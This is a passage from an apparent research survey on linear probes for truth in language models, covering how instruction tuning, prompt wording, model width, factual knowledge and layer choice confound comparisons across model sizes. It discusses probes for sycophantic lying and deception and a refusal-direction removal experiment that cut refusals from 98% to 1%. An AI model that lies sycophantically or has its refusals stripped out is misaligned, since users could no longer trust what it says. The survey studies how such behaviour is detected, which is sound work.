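The base model's probe is as accurate on the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own probe, averaging 93.2% against 92.7%. The base model's direction also changes the Instruct model's answers about as strongly as the Instruct model's own direction does. Results for the fine-tuned version and for Mistral-7B are similar.

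The base probe is more accurate on the Instruct model than on the base model it came from, where it averages 89.5%. Most of that difference comes from the city statements. Tuning seems to have made true and false statements easier to classify along a direction that already existed. Part of the gain could be due to the probes' fixed cut-off, though, because the study reports accuracy instead of AUROC.

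The direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests transfers much less well between versions than the truth direction does. When Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusal, removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut them to 95%. The method can therefore detect when tuning has changed a direction, which makes the result for truth more convincing.

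The researchers read the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model may already have computed its answer. The shared direction could therefore partly be a direction for answering "TRUE", which both versions have to do after the same four examples. Reading the activations at the full stop of a statement presented alone would test more directly whether tuning preserves the representation of truth.

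Activation patching gave similar results for where base and Instruct models store facts. Their maps of influential tokens and layers had correlations of 0.98 or more on every dataset. The researchers set weak effects to zero before comparing the maps, so the correlations mainly show that the strong effects are in the same places. Vectors from the base model nearly always worked when patched into a tuned model, but those from a tuned model often failed in the base model. Tuning therefore appears to add new representations of facts while the old ones remain usable.

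### Does tuning move the best layer?

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares base and tuned versions of two Llama and two Qwen2.5 models, using the average transfer between types of truth to choose a layer. The best layer is the same in both versions of every model, but scores fall more steeply after it in the base models. A researcher who probes a late layer could therefore conclude that a base model represents truth less generally than its tuned version, even though the two are much closer in the middle layers.

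The researchers tested only every fifth layer of the 70B model and every second layer of the 14B model, so they could have missed a small shift in either. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested layers at finer intervals, and their results suggest there may be a small shift. The table shows how many layers later (+) or earlier (−) their three-class probe peaks after tuning, for the six models they tested in exactly matching versions.

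| Model | Layers | City locations | Uses of medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | +2 | +5 | +2 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | −7 | +3 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | −2 | −2 | +8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | +2 | +3 | +2 |

The peak is later in 14 of the 18 comparisons, typically by about two layers. The large shift for Mistral on city statements means little, because the probe scores 0.99 in both versions. The pattern also depends on the probe. With the mean-difference probe, the peak on the city and medicine datasets is later in five comparisons, earlier in six and unchanged in one.

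The two studies are compatible if tuning mainly keeps the signal strong into later layers. When scores decline more slowly after the peak, more of the later layers score close to the best, and noise more often gives one of them the highest score. The measured peak can then shift a layer or two later even if the signal becomes readable at the same layer as before.

### Why tuning can make truth look more or less general

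Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that probes transfer better between their three datasets in tuned models than in base models. On datasets the probe was not trained on, the average MCC is 0.772 in tuned models and 0.682 in base models. They give standard errors of 0.002, but scores vary so much between models that 0.02 is more plausible. The difference is especially large for Llama-3.2-3B, whose tuned version scores 1.6 times as high as its base version when probes are trained on city statements.

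Instruction tuning hardly changes in-domain performance. Across the six matching pairs and three datasets, the average MCC is 0.91 both before and after tuning, although these scores exclude statements on which the probe abstained. By this measure, tuning makes the representation of truth more general without making true and false statements easier to separate.

Two details weaken the comparison of averages. The tuned group includes two Llama models with further medical training that have no base counterparts in the study, and transfer drops markedly in Gemma-7B after tuning. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tuning made almost no difference to how many negated topics the probes transferred to.

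For sycophantic lying, tuning has the opposite effect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on ordinary truth and tested on sycophantic lying had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base 8B and 70B Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the tuned ones. Transfer also fell in Llama-3.2-3B, and probes trained on sycophantic lying did worse on ordinary truth.

The researchers suggest that this change may help explain why tuned models are more sycophantic. The timing is consistent with this, but they didn't test whether moving the representations back would reduce sycophancy. Also, the dataset consists of answers that a model itself changed to please the user, so the base and tuned versions may have been tested on different questions.

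The same effect appears in Qwen2.5-7B and 14B only when the probes have stronger regularization, a penalty on large weights. To see why that could matter, let $y_i$ be +1 for true items and −1 for false ones. Regularized logistic regression then minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. With a very large $\alpha$, the weights stay close to zero, and if the two classes have equal numbers of items, the solution is approximately

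$$w \approx \frac{n}{4\alpha}\,(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

This points in the same direction as a mass-mean probe. With a small penalty, the probe can instead put large weights on directions along which the activations barely vary. The Qwen experiments used penalties of 0.0001 and 1. A penalty of 1 may be far from the limit in the formula, but it moves the probe towards the difference of means.

The Qwen result may therefore mean that tuning changed the most prominent differences between true and false items more than it changed the fainter directions that a less restricted probe can use. Tuning makes it harder to find, from facts alone, a direction that covers both ordinary truth and sycophantic lying. A probe trained jointly on both still works in the tuned 70B model, so tuning doesn't remove that direction.

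Other kinds of further training can also make a property easier for probes to detect. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that probes for whether a maths problem is solvable score higher in reasoning models than in the corresponding Instruct models. Solvability is different from the truth of a statement, so this result doesn't show that reasoning training makes truth more linear.

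### What happens when the prompt asks about truth?

A prompt can change the truth direction without changing the model's weights. Poulis and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the same statement. In the first, the model gets only "The city of Paris is in France." In the second, "Is the following correct?" comes before the statement and "Answer:" comes after it. They trained probes on the activation at the last token, which is the full stop in the first case and the colon in the second.

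In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions from the two prompts were almost perpendicular for simple facts, negated facts and conjunctions. For arithmetic and counting, they became more similar in the last layers. Poulis and colleagues also tried other questions, including one asking for "TRUE or FALSE" and one asking whether the model can evaluate the statement. All the questions gave similar directions.

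Probes with perpendicular weights might still transfer, so the researchers also took probes trained on bare statements and tested them on activations from the question prompt. Performance dropped sharply at some layers for simple and negated facts, and was consistently much worse for the three counting tasks. Arithmetic probes had smaller drops, the largest at layer 12, where they were already weak.

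Yet within the question prompts, probes transferred better from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, questions raised the average AUROC of probes trained on one-step sums from 0.96 to 1.0 on the three simplest factual tasks. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly with bare statements but reached 0.96 with questions. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor with every prompt.

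Questions in the prompt helped in some cases, but they also made some tasks, especially counting over two cities, readable only at later layers, and sometimes lowered the best in-domain score. With "Is the following correct?", a probe trained on three-step sums had an AUROC of only 0.59 on that same task.

### Is the cause the question or the extra words?

The two prompts also differ in length and in their last token, so Poulis and colleagues ran several controls. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop barely changed the direction. Removing "Answer" but keeping the question made the direction closely match the one from bare statements.

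For the remaining controls, they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, either "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." These prompts also changed the direction, though less than the questions did, and transfer between tasks was similar to transfer with bare statements. Prompt length alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

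Removing "Answer" mostly undoes the change, so the question seems to have little effect on how the model represents truth at the end of the statement. The direction at the full stop stays nearly the same, even though the question comes before the statement and the model could use it while processing the statement. The large change appears at the later position, just before the reply.

The probes may therefore detect the truth of a statement when applied at the end of a bare statement, but the verdict the model is about to give when applied after "Answer:". The model could easily represent a verdict about a sum the same way as a verdict about a city, which would explain the better transfer. The similarity between prompts that ask for "TRUE or FALSE" and prompts that call for "yes" or "no" suggests that the verdict is more abstract than a particular word.

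Asking "Is the following incorrect?" would help to test this explanation. A probe trained with "correct" in the question should then rank false statements above true ones if it detects agreement with the question, but should still rank true statements higher if it detects truth.

The prompt's effect depends on the model family, but the smaller and larger models within each family follow the same pattern. Llama-3.2-3B behaves like the 8B model, while in both Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b the clearest improvement is in transfer from counting to simple facts, not from arithmetic. All four models are instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show how a base model would respond to the same questions.

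### What this means for comparing model sizes

Mixing base and tuned models can create or hide an effect of size. The AUROCs for sycophantic lying show how:

| Comparison | 8B model | 70B model | Apparent effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both base | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Both tuned | 0.59 | 0.62 | +0.03 |
| Base 8B, tuned 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 | −0.12 |
| Tuned 8B, base 70B | 0.59 | 0.74 | +0.15 |

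In these comparisons, tuning affects the generality of truth directions far more than a ninefold difference in parameters does. Comparing only the last pair would therefore suggest that truth directions become much more general with size, while the opposite mix of size and tuning would suggest that they become less general.

The effect of instruction tuning depends on the model and the task, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for it. Tuning improves transfer between facts in most of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's models, worsens it in Gemma-7B, and worsens transfer to sycophantic lying in Llama. Comparing only tuned models is better, but developers may tune the small and large models in a family differently. Comparing only base models, as Wu and Wei do with 20 of them, avoids that problem.

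Prompts also need to match across model sizes. A study might give bare statements to small base models and questions to large tuned ones, because tuned models follow instructions better. It could then find much better transfer from two-step sums to facts in the large models even if size had no effect. The token at which activations are read has to match too, since the full stop of a statement and the colon after "Answer" can give nearly perpendicular directions in the same model.

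A fair test would probe the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model at every layer, with and without a question about truth in the prompt. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* comes closest, with both versions of Llama models at 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, but it doesn't test whether asking about truth changes the results.

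## Could something other than size explain the differences?

Other differences between models could explain part of what looks like an effect of size. Larger models usually have a wider residual stream and store more facts, and models from different families differ in their training. Comparisons become even harder if researchers tune a probe on one model and reuse the settings on others. Simple controls exist for most of these problems, but few studies of truth directions use them.

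### Width lets a probe fit any labels

A linear probe has one weight for each dimension of the residual stream, so it has more weights to adjust in a wider model. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how much freedom this gives. Take $p$ points in $N$ dimensions, and assume that they are in general position, meaning that every set of $N$ or fewer points is linearly independent. There are $2^p$ ways to label the points true or false. A flat boundary through the origin can separate exactly

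$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

of these labelings.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula for $C(p,N)$, the number of separable labelings of $p$ points in $N$ dimensions, by adding one point at a time. Any separable labeling of the old points stays separable with at least one label for the new point. Both labels work if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one dimension, so both labels work for $C(p,N-1)$ of the old labelings, which gives $C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$. For four points in two dimensions, 8 of the 16 possible labelings are separable.

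If there are no more points than dimensions, the formula gives $2^p$, so a flat boundary can separate the two classes under any labeling. Poulis and colleagues trained their probes for simple facts on 1,116 statements. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and Gemma-2-2b, the narrowest of their models, has 2,304. In either model, a probe could therefore fit those statements perfectly even if the labels were random. Poulis and colleagues also subtract the average activation, which rules out only the labelings that put every statement in the same class.

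The share of labelings that a linear boundary can separate rises abruptly with the number of dimensions. For 1,116 points, it is about 0.3% in 512 dimensions, half in 558 and over 99% in 600. Perfect accuracy on the training items is therefore no evidence of a truth direction once the model's width exceeds roughly half the number of items.

Cover also asked when the training points determine the label of a new point. A new point is ambiguous if one boundary that fits the training labels puts it on the true side and another puts it on the false side. With 1,116 training points in 4,096 dimensions, every new point is ambiguous. With random labels, reducing the ambiguous share to one in ten would take about 45,000 training points. Only held-out scores are therefore evidence, because a probe trained on 1,116 statements cannot score well on new ones unless the activations contain a real pattern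 and the training method picked a boundary that follows it.

Width can still affect held-out scores, and not always upwards. Suppose true and false statements differ by $\Delta$ standard deviations along one direction, and the other dimensions contain only noise of the same size. A mass-mean probe trained on $n$ balanced items in $d$ dimensions then has a held-out AUROC of about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2\,(\Delta^2 + 4d/n)}}\right)$$

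where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\Delta = 2$ and 1,116 items, this is 0.79 for a width of 2,304 and 0.74 for 4,096. Extra dimensions that contain only noise make the probe worse. In practice they may also contain useful signals, and this seems to matter more, since Wu and Wei found that probes on larger models needed fewer labels.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels and train the probe again. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this with 13 model checkpoints from 90 million to 32 billion parameters, using a three-class label that describes the evidence given to the model. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and from 0.326 to 0.341 with shuffled labels, which is close to the one in three expected from guessing.

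The result rules out the possibility that wide models get high held-out scores by fitting arbitrary labels. However, the probe could have learned any feature that happens to track the real labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more demanding test. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by recognizing individual words and memorizing their labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

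A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% accurate on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The hidden-layer probe's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo represents parts of speech.

Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Individual words seem to be easier to recognize in the first layer, which could explain its slightly higher accuracy. A truth probe's best layer might change for the same reason.

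A control task for truth could give every city a random label, so that, for example, all statements about Paris count as "true" and all statements about Denver as "false". In Marks and Tegmark's data, each city appears in one true statement and one false one. A probe that memorized Paris as "true" from the true statement would misclassify the false one if it was in the test set. Memorizing cities therefore can't raise the truth score on this dataset, but it could lower it, perhaps by different amounts in different models.

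*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such control tasks differ too much from real language. The best strategy for a control task is to memorize the label of each known word and guess the most common label for new words. The task makes a word like "love" always a noun or always a verb, although it can be either in real text. Low selectivity may therefore mean only that individual words are easy to recognize, which is not a flaw in how a model represents truth.

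As another control, *How High Is 0.6?* trained classifiers on only the words of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without the model's activations, and tested how well they transferred. When trained on both kinds of number comparison and tested on Spanish translations, the word classifiers had an accuracy of 0.49, while the probes on the 13B and 70B models both reached 0.97, so wording can't explain the probes' transfer.

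Wording alone could explain why the 13B model's probe fails to transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements. The probe's accuracy is 0.07, close to the 0.00 of a classifier that sees only the words. Such a classifier can learn that a high first number and a low second number make a "larger than" statement true, but this rule is wrong for every "smaller than" statement. The 13B probe behaves almost as if it had learned the same rule, whereas the 70B probe does not.

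### Gemma 3 probes with the same number of inputs

Researchers can also give the probe the same number of inputs in every model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this by projecting activations onto 64 random directions. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compares atomistic models whose widths range from 128 to 1,008. It reduces each model's representations to 128 principal components and finds that the ranking of the models stays the same.

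Kumar trained deception probes on different numbers of principal components in four Gemma 3 models, so the same comparison can be made across sizes. The table gives the probes' AUROC on the factual questions.

| Principal components | 1B (width 1,152) | 4B (width 2,560) | 12B (width 3,840) | 27B (width 5,376) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .609 | .661 | .804 | .672 |
| 3 | .816 | .963 | .845 | .819 |
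| 5 | .908 | .981 | .938 | .990 |
| 10 | .977 | .994 | .984 | .997 |
| 50 | .999 | .997 | .994 | .999 |

Results do not improve steadily with size. With one component, the 12B model does best, and with three, the 4B model is far ahead of the other three. With five, the 27B model is the best and the 1B model the worst, but 4B still beats 12B. Comparing only the 1B and 27B models would show a clear effect of size with five components (.908 against .990) but almost none with three (.816 against .819).

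A linear probe on the full activations uses a single direction, and it has an AUROC of at least 0.998 in all four models. This contradicts Kumar's claim that the low scores with one component prove that no single direction represents deception. The first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most, whatever the cause, so the scores with few components measure how prominent the signal is, not how many directions it needs.

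The comparison has other weaknesses. The probes may be detecting the instruction to lie, and Kumar's best layers for the four models are at very different depths. Using equal numbers of components keeps the probes for wider models from having extra weights, but a wider model may still have more room to represent truth separately from other features. Testing that would require models that differ in width but have the same depth and training data.

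### Larger models know more facts

A small model that has never learned many of the facts in a test will get a low probe score, even if its representation of the facts it has learned is perfectly linear.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model knows a fraction $q$ of the facts behind a test and treats the rest as true or false at random. A probe that reads the model's verdict without error will then have

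$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

because the model's verdict is right for every known fact and for half of the others. A model that knows 40% of the facts gets 0.70, and one that knows 80% gets 0.90. The two models represent truth equally well by assumption, so knowledge alone accounts for the gap of 0.20.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how much factual recall depends on size. They asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, used an automated system to check whether the references were real, and scored them from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. Across 16 models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average score rose linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count ($R^2 = 0.79$). In the Llama family, ten times as many parameters added about 0.22 to the score.

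How often a topic appears in training text matters too. Smith and colleagues estimated this from the number of scholarly works on the topic, $S$, and fitted the formula

$$\text{recall} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions. For a topic with a million works, it gives 0.24 for a 7B model and 0.57 for a 70B model. For a topic with a thousand works, it gives 0.07 and 0.25. Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B base model.

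Listing references from memory is much harder than recognizing that Paris is in France, so these figures overstate the knowledge gap for simple statements. But the gap is probably substantial for tests built from Wikidata or other assorted facts, such as Wu and Wei's. The type of fact can matter a lot even at a fixed model size. In one of Vicidomini's experiments on small models, the AUROC was 0.795 on assorted facts that the model often knew and 0.656 on TruthfulQA, whose questions are more ambiguous.

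To remove this difference, a researcher can ask every model to complete each fact, keep only the facts that all of them get right, and build the true and false statements from those. Filtering the facts separately for each model would give larger models a harder test, since they know more obscure facts. Tamoyan and colleagues label facts separately for each model, which is why the baseline in their Pythia results changes with size.

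Filtering has drawbacks. Vicidomini's smallest Qwen2.5 model completed only 28% of 200 prompts, so a comparison that included it would keep at most 56 facts. Those would also be the easiest facts, on which every model may score near 1. The filter will also remove some facts that a model knows, because a model can represent a fact but answer wrongly. It may be best to report results both for all facts and for the shared ones. If the effect of size disappears on the shared facts while scores are still well below 1, differences in knowledge probably explain the effect.

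### A recent 2B model is not a small LLaMA-2

Model families differ in their training text, the amount of it and the training methods. Meta trained all three LLaMA-2 models on about 2 trillion tokens, so the amount of text can't explain differences among them. But it trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, so differences between Llama-3.1-8B and LLaMA-2-13B could reflect training as well as size.

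The amount of training text can also vary within a family. Google trained Gemma-2-2b on about 2 trillion tokens and Gemma-2-9b on about 8 trillion. It trained both by distillation, in which a model learns to match a larger model's next-token probabilities instead of learning only from the token that actually came next. A distilled 2B model may therefore represent truth better than an ordinary 2B model, so its results can't be attributed to size alone.

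Differences in training can matter as much as a large difference in size. Smith and colleagues found gaps in recall of up to 0.23 between models with the same number of parameters, about as much as a tenfold increase in size adds within the Llama family. In *Knowing Before Answering*, the probe on Qwen3.5-2B had an accuracy of 0.85, while the probes on Llama-3.2-3B and the much larger gpt-oss-20b both had 0.82. Those probes don't predict truth, but differences in training would also affect comparisons between truth probes.

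The Pythia models avoid this problem because they share their training text. Researchers could also use their checkpoints to separate size from knowledge. They could compare one of the Pythia-6.9B checkpoints that Ravfogel and colleagues probed with a smaller Pythia model's checkpoint that completes about as many of the same facts. If probes on the two scored about the same, size would seem to matter mainly because larger models learn more facts. If the probe on the smaller model scored much lower, size would probably have an effect of its own.

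### Settings tuned on one model

Marks and Tegmark designed both their number comparisons and their "likely" text around the original LLaMA-13B. The 100th most likely word for that model may rank quite differently for LLaMA-2-7B or 70B, so the control isn't equally strict at each size. The choice of probe also affects the comparison, because mass-mean probes did worse than the other kinds only at 7B. A study that used only mass-mean probes would have found a larger improvement from 7B to 13B.

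The choice of layer can create an apparent effect of size. Kumar's probes trained on plain answers averaged an AUROC of 0.759 on eight other styles in the 4B model but only 0.485 in the 27B model. In a later experiment, Kumar used layer 34 of the 27B model instead of layer 27, and the probe trained only on plain answers averaged 0.918 on the same eight styles. Its AUROC on robotic answers rose from 0.429 to 0.998.

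The 4B model's probe averaged 0.910 in the later experiment, so the large gap between the two sizes disappeared. Kumar attributes the original gap to narrow training data, but the gap disappeared even for probes trained only on that data. A poor choice of layer seems to explain at least part of the gap. Something else may also have changed between the experiments, because the 4B model's score rose as well and Kumar doesn't explain why.

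The size of the activations can also affect results. Poulis and colleagues use the same penalty on large weights for every model and layer. If one model's activations are ten times as large as another's, its probe needs weights a tenth as large to give the same scores. A penalty on squared weights is then a hundredth as large, so the same setting restricts that probe much less. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling the activations to a common size or by choosing the penalty separately for each model, as Kumar does.

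Training probes too briefly could make it look as if there is a minimum model size when there isn't. The best evidence for a minimum is that Tamoyan and colleagues' probe for factual recall barely worked on Pythia-70M. They trained every probe for three passes over the data, with a low learning rate. The Pythia-70M probe ended with an average training loss of 0.473, almost the same as the 0.474 it would have had if it ignored the activations and always predicted the overall share of known facts.

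The probe on Pythia-70M evidently stopped training far short of its best fit. Fitting $d$ weights to $n$ labels by logistic regression lowers the training loss by about $d/(2n)$ even when the labels are pure noise. Pythia-70M has a width of 512, and the dataset has at most 16,000 facts (four kinds of entity, 1,000 of each, with four relations), of which 70% are for training, so the loss should have fallen by at least 0.02. It fell by about 0.001. More training might have raised the probe's AUROC, and that possibility weakens the case for a minimum size.

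### What three or four sizes can show

A study that compares three models has only three data points about size, even if it tests thousands of statements. Testing more statements makes each model's score more precise, but it doesn't show how much the score would differ for a model of the same size trained on different data or from a different random starting point.

The standard formula for fitting a line shows how much this matters. Let $x_i$ be the logarithm (base 10) of each model's size, and let $s$ be the typical scatter of scores around the line for reasons other than size. With $m$ models, the 95% margin of error on the change per tenfold increase in size is

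$$\frac{t_{m-2}\; s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}}$$

where $t_{m-2}$ is a multiplier that is very large when there are few models. The table uses an AUROC scatter of 0.02, which is modest considering that Vicidomini's probes on three models of about 1B parameters scored from 0.644 to 0.831.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Multiplier | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 7, 13, 70 | 12.7 | ±0.35 |
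| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 4.3 | ±0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 2.6 | ±0.03 |

With three models, even a rise from 0.65 to 0.95 for a tenfold increase in size would be within the margin of error. Seven models give a usable estimate, partly because they cover a much wider range of sizes. In Kumar's actual scores for four models, using five principal components, the best-fitting line rises by 0.04 for each tenfold increase in size, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.18.

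A perfect ordering by size is also weak evidence when there are few models. If size had no effect, three models would still have a one in six chance of ranking from worst to best in order of size. Among five such families, the chance of at least one perfect trend would be about 60%. With four models in a family, the chance for each family falls to one in 24.

One unusual model can also dominate the result for a small family. In Smith and colleagues' data, recall rises by 0.22 to 0.24 with a tenfold increase in size in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, but by 0.37 in Qwen3. The Qwen3 figure comes from three models, the smallest of which has a recall of just 0.054. Smith and colleagues therefore treat the results for single families as descriptions, not tests. Their six Llama models also cover only four sizes.

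Establishing a threshold takes more models than establishing a trend. Three models can't determine a curve with a threshold, because it has at least four unknowns: the score below the threshold, the score above it, its location and how sharply the score rises there. If the 7B model scores low and the 13B and 70B models score high, a sudden jump at 10B would fit, and so would a gradual rise that began at 1B and levelled off at 13B. Distinguishing the two would take several models between 1B and 13B with the same training data, and preferably more than one training run at each size.
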